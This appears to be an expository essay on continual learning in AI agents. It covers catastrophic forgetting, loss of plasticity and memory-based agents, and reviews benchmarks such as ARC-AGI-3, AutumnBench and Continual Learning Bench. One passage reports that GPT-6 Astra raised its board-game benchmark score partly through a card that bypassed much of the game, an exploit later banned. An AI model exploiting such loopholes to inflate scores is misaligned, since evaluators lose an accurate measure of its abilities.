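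Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid world that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. On every step the world has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching version, and the agent is not told when this happens. They compared a Q-learning agent that kept its learning rate at 0.1 with one that gradually reduced its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward on average, a result they call unsurprising.

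*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that the field's standard tools work against this kind of learning: the usual formal model of the environment, the search for optimal policies, the use of expected total reward as the main measure, and benchmarks divided into episodes. Each of these supports the others. For example, if a benchmark returns the robot to the lobby of an unchanged building after every trip, it makes sense to look for one best policy.

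### Does the argument require changing weights?

Abel and colleagues' definition doesn't mention weights, and whether an agent counts as a continual learner under it depends on the basis. Suppose the robot always follows the same rule: take the detour if it has found the door locked within the past day, and otherwise try the door. Relative to the basis of lists, the robot keeps switching forever, so it is a continual learner. If the basis includes the rule, the robot has always followed a single member of the basis and counts as never having learned anything.

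Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, a different basis can turn any continual problem into an ordinary one. But they argue that limits on computing power and memory restrict what engineers can build, so the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice. One natural basis is the set of all possible weights for a particular neural network.

A language model with frozen weights and a store of notes resembles the robot with the unchanging rule. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a relevant skill from its memory, uses it, and then revises the memory in the light of the result. If $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$ and $\mu$ is the rule for retrieving an item $c$ from it, the agent's policy in state $s$ is

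$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \sum_c \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The language model $p_{\text{LLM}}$ never changes, but the policy changes whenever the memory does. The argument for endless learning requires only that some lasting part of the agent keeps changing, and notes in memory meet that condition. The case for changing the weights therefore has to be based on what notes do badly. The agent's limited capacity still matters, because the network can read only some of its notes at a time and something has to choose which ones.

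### Forgetting old knowledge

Changing a neural network's weights to correct one fact can damage others, because the network stores many facts in the same weights. With a table of transition probabilities, the robot can correct one entry and leave the rest alone.

Suppose a robot uses a tiny network to predict whether a door will open by adding two weights. The first applies to every door and the second only to doors in the workshop. Both are 0.5, so the network correctly predicts 1 for a workshop door. The robot then spends a week in the dock room, where the door is locked and the prediction should be 0. Training lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the prediction for the workshop door falls to 0.5, although nothing in the workshop has changed. Weights of 0 and 1 would be right for both doors, but training in the dock room alone won't produce them. Researchers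 call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting* or *catastrophic interference*.

The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored experiences with new ones. If the robot keeps training on its workshop records during its week in the dock room, the weights move to 0 and 1. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen describes a theory that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing a new memory quickly and the cortex then learning it gradually, mixed with other experiences.

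Replay helps only while the old records are true. If the robot's goal changes from the dock to the storeroom, its records of where each door led are still correct, so its knowledge of transitions can carry over to the new goal. The robot still needs those records, because the new errand takes it to different rooms and a network trained only on those rooms could forget the others. But if someone locks a door, the records of going through it become misleading. With 1,000 old records of success and ten new records of failure, a network that gives them equal weight will predict that the door opens 99% of the time.

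Replay can also fail when only the reward changes. In Wan and colleagues' test, PlaNet and DreamerV2 made errors whether the old records were kept or deleted. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting* proposes deleting only the old records that are close to new ones. This works for a local change but not a widespread one. If a security system locks every door at six o'clock, one failed try should make the robot doubt records from all over the building. For a change of goal, a simpler solution is to store moves separately from rewards, so the agent can keep the moves and recalculate the rewards.

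### Losing the ability to learn

In *loss of plasticity*, earlier learning makes it harder for a network to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this in a study for the journal *Nature*. Sutton was one of the researchers. They trained standard networks on long series of tasks:

| Task | What changed | Early result | Later result |
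|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two kinds of image apart | A new pair of kinds for each task | Up to 88% correct | Near or below a simple linear network by the 2,000th task |
| Sort images into a growing set of classes | Five more classes at a time, up to 100 | Better than a network retrained from scratch | 5% less accurate than a retrained network at 100 classes |
| Make a simulated ant walk | Friction with the floor, every 2 million steps | Good until the first change | Worse and worse with further changes |
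| Make the ant walk on an unchanging floor | Nothing | Improved for about 3 million steps | Failed in every episode after 20 million steps |

The image pairs came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes allow half a million different pairs. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning. In the second experiment, the researchers kept training the network on the old classes so that forgetting could not explain the result. The last experiment shows that an agent can lose plasticity even in a stable world, because changes in its own behaviour change the data it learns from.

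In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input. In a common type of network, a unit that always outputs zero has no effect on the error, so gradient descent never adjusts it and it stays inactive. Many of the remaining units did nearly the same thing, and the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, gives new random weights to a tiny proportion of the less-used units at every step. It prevented the decline on both image tasks and, together with a slight penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the ant.

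"Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" concludes that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component. Its results only partly support this. On the image pairs, networks trained with a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The same penalty worked less well for the ant on the unchanging floor, because the weights became so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

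Lampinen argues that later work has made both failures look less fundamental. A network that seems to have forgotten a task often keeps the relevant information in its earlier layers, and retraining only the output layers can recover it. Weight penalties and layer normalisation, which keeps activity within a standard range, can reduce loss of plasticity. However, Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made loss of plasticity worse in their experiments. Some researchers think that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate the problem and that networks may stay plastic if the world changes gradually.

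How much a network forgets may also depend on its size. Earlier studies often used small networks, and Lampinen cites evidence that larger ones forget less, especially if they have already trained on a lot of varied data. Developers train large language models in several stages with very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned before. This is good evidence that a large network can retain earlier learning through a few big changes in its training data, but an agent that learns throughout its use might go through thousands. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, so the effect of scale is still in dispute.

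Forgetting little and staying plastic may not be enough to keep an agent learning. Lewandowski and colleagues built model-based agents that look for experiences they can't yet predict but could learn to. As an agent changes its behaviour, it creates new things for itself to learn. Standard deep networks struggled to keep learning this way. Deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler relationships, did better and improved with size.

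### Two designs for lifelong learning

Sutton's OaK architecture, which he presented in a 2025 lecture, is a plan for an agent in which every component keeps learning. The name stands for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a way of behaving that has a stopping point, such as "go to the workshop". The agent builds up its knowledge in five steps:

1. It constructs a new feature of its experience, such as being near the parcel shelf.
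2. It sets itself the sub-task of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that achieves the sub-task.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and what happens on the way.
5. It uses that model to plan.

The agent can then plan in large steps and build further features from each new option. OaK also gives every weight its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts from experience. A robot could learn quickly about doors that people lock and slowly about a door that sticks. Sutton describes OaK as a vision. It depends on networks that can learn indefinitely, which networks trained with the standard methods in the *Nature* study could not do.

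*Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) describes an agent that stores its knowledge as many small models instead of in shared weights. Each model has a condition on the left and a result on the right. For example, one might be "take the right-hand door from the dock room" → "be in the storeroom". The agent can use this model forwards to predict what will happen, or backwards to turn the goal of being in the storeroom into the sub-goal of taking that door. It starts from a small seed that includes at least one goal and one action it can perform.

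When a model's prediction fails, the agent splits its condition. For example, if the door was unexpectedly locked while a red light was on, the agent keeps the old model for when the light is off and adds a new one for when the light is on. When a prediction succeeds, the agent tries a more general version of the model with fewer conditions. It can also compress a chain of models into one to save computation. The agent tests each new version alongside the existing models and adopts it only if it does better.

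Using the same models for prediction and action helps the agent find causes. Suppose a switch turns on both a lamp and a fan. The agent can predict perfectly from the lamp whether the fan is on, but if it tries to stop the fan by removing the bulb, it will fail and discard the model that links the lamp to the fan. Only the models that start from the switch work for both prediction and action.

Thórisson and Talbot say that new knowledge can be added in this way without catastrophic forgetting, which is plausible because the agent can correct one model without changing the others. They argue that each change is an improvement, but this assumes that a prediction that was right for a given situation will stay right. If people lock the door unpredictably and no light shows that it is locked, the agent has no observation it can use to split the condition. They report that earlier systems based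 on these methods learned complex tasks and some spoken language by observation, but they leave open how far the approach scales. They also say that Conant and Ashby proved that a learning mind must model its surroundings, but the theorem establishes much less than that.

### Can imitation teach a system to keep learning?

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release because, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), updating them requires training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting, and means repeating evaluations and safety checks each time. In 2025, according to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying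 solution in 2026.

Byrnes argues that a system cannot learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner. Suppose engineers train a network to predict another agent's moves as that agent learns the Atari game Breakout over a million weight updates. They then freeze the network's weights and let it play. The network may imitate a beginner or an expert well, but to improve as the original agent did, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight updates using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by discovering and running the other agent's learning algorithm. A real network can only find the closest approximation that its own fixed computation allows.

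Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model could not solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. The concepts build on each other, so eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices. The model has a fixed number of layers to make sense of the text before it produces the next word, and then it starts again with the same weights. A student with the same books would take weeks or months to learn the subject, but the student's brain would change along the way.

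Critics reply that a model can write as it thinks. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, so the first layers can use conclusions the last layers reached earlier. A model could explain matrices to itself in terms it finds easy and use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing notes that help later. Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch each time. Byrnes underestimates how much a good explanation can help, since a model could write many and keep those that work. But the critics haven't shown that any explanation would be good enough, and nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

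Some researchers report that networks trained on other agents' learning histories have learned to learn. Byrnes objects that if a network reaches a high score faster than its teacher, it may just have copied the teacher's final strategy. A better test would end the training data before the teacher becomes good, then check whether the network goes on to beat the best play it has seen.

Even if Byrnes is right, the limit may come from frozen weights and the standard design of language models rather than from imitation itself. A network that imitated people but also updated some of its weights during use would not have this limit.

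### Notes, retrieval and retraining

*Learning on the Job* tested how much a frozen model can gain from notes. After each task, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. It wrote its own lessons, keeping approaches that worked and marking those that failed. The researchers then gave two models each other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate on a single try was 22.4 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with none, and Sonnet's was 6.6 points higher with Mistral's.

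The notes therefore contained knowledge that didn't depend on the weights of the model that wrote them. People can inspect the notes, correct them and give them to another agent. But a record of which approaches worked isn't necessarily a model of how the world responds, and it may not help when a new goal calls for a different approach.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls an agent of this type a frozen novice. It may do much better with its notes, but without them it is no more competent than on its first day, because its weights are frozen. This matters in practice only when the right notes fail to reach the network. If a plan depends on five notes and the agent has an independent 90% chance of retrieving each, it has a 59% chance of getting them all. With twenty notes, the chance falls to 12%. Notes are therefore likely to work better for isolated facts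 than for a subject like linear algebra, where each idea depends on many others. The paper recommends training the network on a condensed version of the agent's experience.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence, one of which concerns a persistent world model. Under this constraint, a system must revise its own learned representation when new evidence arrives, so a frozen network that retrieves from a store of documents doesn't have an updated world model. Bakshi offers this as a candidate constraint that needs further investigation and reports no experiment on it.

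If a world model is whatever lets an agent predict the results of its actions, it shouldn't matter where the model is stored. A robot that reads the note "the door is locked" before it plans has an updated model. Bakshi's distinction matters if the note fails to affect predictions that depend on it. The robot might answer correctly when asked about the door, yet still head for it from the lobby because nothing in the errand prompted it to look up the note. The successor representation had a similar fault, since an agent that had encountered the barrier still chose the blocked route when it started further away.

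Storing the fact in the weights doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test that writes invented facts into a model's weights one after another. Most of these facts contradict what the model already knows. The test then asks five types of question about each fact, to distinguish a model that can only repeat it from one that can reason with it. The same test would work for facts stored in notes.

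Developers can also update the weights from time to time. According to an article in Transformer, they have to retrain a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material, but a reader of the article objects that developers can continue training the existing model with some older data mixed in. The coding company Cursor has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. A cheaper method, *low-rank adaptation*, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. It works for small changes but not for large new skills.

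Google researchers have tried to build such updates into the network. Their Titans design has a small memory module that changes its weights when something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning, which came later, combines weights that change quickly with weights that change slowly. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu thinks a system that learned like a person would also have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

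The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Lampinen is less certain and sees the main remaining problem as *cumulative learning*, in which each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models can often learn a new task from their input, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge over to later tasks. Lampinen thinks combining notes, retrieval and regular training on the notes may be enough. If not, researchers may have to remove the sharp division between what a model learns from its input and what it stores in its weights, since brains learn over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

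Lampinen adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, because a model that learns a new field less efficiently than a mathematician can still produce new insights in it. Developers who know the goal in advance can train the model on what it will need, but they can't do this for an agent that must pursue whatever goal comes next, in places where nobody has yet collected data.

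## How present AI systems do in unfamiliar environments

A robot that has fetched parcels in one building for a year may have learned how the building works, or it may only have practised that errand. To find out which, a tester needs to put the robot in a building it has never seen and let it explore without any reward, so that it can't just learn which moves are rewarded. The tester should set a goal or ask a question only after the robot has explored, and it should be one the robot has had no chance to practise.

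The first condition is hard to meet for language models because they have read about so much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems with abstract puzzles, gave Google's Gemini 3 some of its earlier puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model named the colour that each number stands for in the published puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned this code. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model had met many such puzzles in training.

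### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a test called WorldTest that comes close to meeting all these conditions. The agent explores an environment for as long as it likes, without reward, and can return it to its starting state at any time. When the agent chooses to stop, the tester turns the environment into a challenge:

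$$\tau(M, \xi) = (M', R, H)$$

Here $M$ is the original environment, $\xi$ is a question drawn at random, $M'$ is an altered environment, $R$ is a scoring rule and $H$ is the number of steps. The answer has to depend on how the whole environment works, so the agent can't just repeat what it saw. Only the agent's behaviour is scored, so people and programs can take the same test.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including games and simulations of processes such as plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

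- *Masked-frame prediction:* the agent watches a recording with parts covered up and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- *Change detection:* one of the world's rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to say when. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
- *Planning:* the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement and can no longer reset the world.

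For the four-room robot, change detection would mean noticing that someone had locked a door, and planning would mean fetching the parcel. The goals are only partly unannounced, because the agent knows the type of task before it explores, though not the particular question. For example, a robot that expects a rule to change could prepare by trying every door several times.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People outperformed all five in every world and on every type of task. In 18 of the worlds, more expensive models did not consistently score higher.

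The human baseline is generous. People made 20 attempts at each problem, while each model made one. The researchers took the 80th-percentile score as human performance because some participants had made little effort. A problem therefore counts as solved by people even if only five of the 20 attempts solved it.

How people and models explored is more informative than the size of the gap between them. Resetting and waiting each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people used, but the two together made up less than 7% for every model. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as an experimenter does to test one change at a time. The models also often kept to the rules they had inferred even after later observations contradicted them, a fault that could lead a robot to plan a route through a door it had seen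 was locked.

### ARC-AGI-3

In the games of ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the agent has to discover what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game allows all of these. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarity to existing games, and kept 110 of the 135 games private.

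If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. So its statement that humans can solve all the games means that some people can solve each game.

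At release, the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, two models from that spring. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never learned that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for Breakout. The models could learn what single actions did but often failed to combine this knowledge into a model of the game that they could use for planning.

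Scores rose quickly over the next eight months. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the dates and most of the highest scores in the table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores in the foundation's standard set-up for the three latest models with two scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
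| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A *provider adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

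Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it had invented. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs to represent each game and search for moves. For a maze with guards, it used one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the component reading of the requirement, since a person could open such a program and correct it, or use it with a different planner. But Astra scored 99.9% with only the adapter, so it did not need to write code to do well.

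These results are strong evidence that an AI system can learn how an unfamiliar world works and use that knowledge to reach a goal it has had to discover, but weaker evidence that it can do so for arbitrary goals. The agent has to find the goal the game's designers chose, and is never given a different one in the same game. The rules are deterministic, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. ARC Prize itself says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

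Developers may also have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 once its format was public. A model trained this way would still have to learn the rules of each new game, but it might become good at learning only games of that kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

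The ability is also recent, and many systems still lack it. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on the foundation's previous set of puzzles, which come with examples and require no exploration, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Improvement over a sequence of tasks

A high score on a series of tasks may come from skill the agent had at the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other they reset it before every task. Its *gain* is the share of the possible improvement that experience brings:

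$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}$$

If a system averages 0.40 when reset and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The tasks come from six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change how some data is stored, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

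| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in its input | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in its input | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Automatic retrieval of memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook revised after each task (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |

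Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for most of their comparisons, though Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4. The sequences were only tens of tasks long, which favours keeping the full history, since a long enough history would exceed the model's context window.

The systems failed in two ways, by forgetting and by failing to learn. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the benchmark, gives an example of each. In the example of forgetting, a model forecast sales too high, then too low, and then returned to its first overestimate. In the example of failing to learn, a system with a notepad dismissed its notes on an epidemiological study as irrelevant when they did apply. On the epidemiology tasks, scores stayed near zero, and the systems appeared to follow misleading correlations.

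These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which a system plays an obscure board game ten times and only the last two games count. Each game has 21 objectives, and the system can keep notes. Epoch measures learning by comparing these results with the same model's results when it plays only two games, without practice. At first, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

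Epoch also tested people, 13 of whom completed the study. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median person's. Part of its initial success came from a card that let it bypass much of the game, which Epoch has since banned. The best human player had also found this trick. An outside audit in July found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of strategies. Epoch decided not to make the agents reorganise their notes, because it considers reorganising them part of the ability it wants to measure.

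*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next, so failing a level also means losing all the later ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get similar results, passing 46% of all levels and completing 24% of tasks. We therefore can't tell from these two figures whether the agent was getting better or worse from one level to the next, especially if later levels are harder.

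### Models inside predictive networks

All these tests measure what a system does, but other researchers have examined what networks learn when trained only to predict sequences. The best-known early case, the Othello network, used an internal representation of the board, but researchers tested it only on legal moves, which it had learned to predict.

In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from taxi journeys in New York. Almost every turn it proposed was legal, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist, and detours made the network much less reliable. The four-room robot could have a similar fault if it had learned which door usually comes next on each journey but not how the rooms connect.

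*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network's knowledge helps with new questions. The researchers give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and see how it predicts the rest. If the network had learned the laws of motion, its predictions should follow them. Networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well, but when adapted to predict forces, they gave answers that did not follow Newton's laws.

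The same method showed that Othello networks tend to treat two boards alike if they allow the same next moves, even when the pieces on them differ. The robot's dock values likewise did not distinguish the two doors out of the workshop. In both cases, training on one task gave no reason to keep a distinction that the task rarely needed.

The results show that accurate prediction is not enough evidence of a reusable model. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the same world, as one would expect if a more faithful model serves more goals. These networks learned from one type of sequence, so the results don't show that a large language model trained on varied text has the same gaps.

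### What changes while a system is in use

Developers still normally freeze a language model's weights before release, according to Asawa. The *Continual Learning Exam* also kept all weights fixed, so its agents could carry what they learned from one task to the next only in stored files, notes and skills.

The exceptions include the best systems in the foundation's 2024 competition, which reached 53.5% on the original set of puzzles using *test-time training*. This method adjusts a network's weights on the puzzle it is trying to solve. But the leading general-purpose models reach high scores on ARC-AGI-3 without changing their weights during play.

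The ARC-AGI-3 scores help separate the effects of retraining and context. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Since the set-up was the same, most of this rise must come from the new model. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves then raised its score to 99.9% without changing its weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been losing its reasoning after every action in the standard set-up.

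The settings and software used with a model affect how its low scores should be interpreted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as accepting general settings that all users can choose but not software made for the benchmark. The distinction is reasonable because hand-made software can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. With one such program, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

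More time in an environment also helps. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and found that average performance after $t$ hours closely followed

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling $S_{\max}$ was 55%, and the agent reached half of it after $t_{\text{mid}} = 0.8$ hours. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.93, the curve gives about 51% after 12 hours. Some of this improvement may come from having more time to try things rather than from understanding the environment better. The gain in *Continual Learning Bench* is better evidence of learning because it compares performance on the same tasks with and without earlier experience.

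### Proofs and software as evidence

AI systems now finish long software tasks and prove famous open conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. If fixed networks can do this, an agent may not need to keep learning how its world works.

These systems may meet the requirement implicitly. By the theorem on many goals, a sufficiently reliable agent must contain a model of the transitions its goals test. Part of that model can be in its notes or in programs it has written, as with Astra's maze. But the theorem applies only to agents that succeed across a finely graded set of goals, and producing one proof, however difficult, does not meet that condition. The explanation is therefore plausible for systems that do many kinds of software work, but nobody has used the theorem's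 procedure to recover a model from one.

Another possibility is that much of this work does not require an updated model. The rules of a formal proof never change, so a mathematician's program can have a perfect model of them, as a chess program does of chess. A proof checker can also check whether its proofs are correct. A programmer's agent can often run its code and read the error message instead of predicting what the code will do, much as Brooks's robots sensed obstacles instead of storing a map. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models could automate work where they already had enough knowledge and could get exact feedback. Success at such work does not count against the requirement, which concerns agents that must also handle other kinds of work.

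The requirement might then matter only where the environment is new and feedback is scarce. This seemed to fit the evidence well in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol could settle an open conjecture but scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish. It fits less well now, because the best systems solve almost all ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed weights, even though the games are new to them and give little feedback beyond whether they have finished a level. The systems still have to learn each game's rules as they play, so the results are evidence only against the need to change weights.

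Models still have difficulty retaining knowledge and revising it. They kept outdated beliefs after a database changed, left contradictions in their notes on a board game, and completed only a few more objectives after eight practice games. Some of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, and learning scores on the board game improved within months. AutumnBench would be a useful next test for the systems that have mastered ARC-AGI-3, because it requires an agent to use what it has learned about one world in three different ways and changes a rule without telling the agent when.
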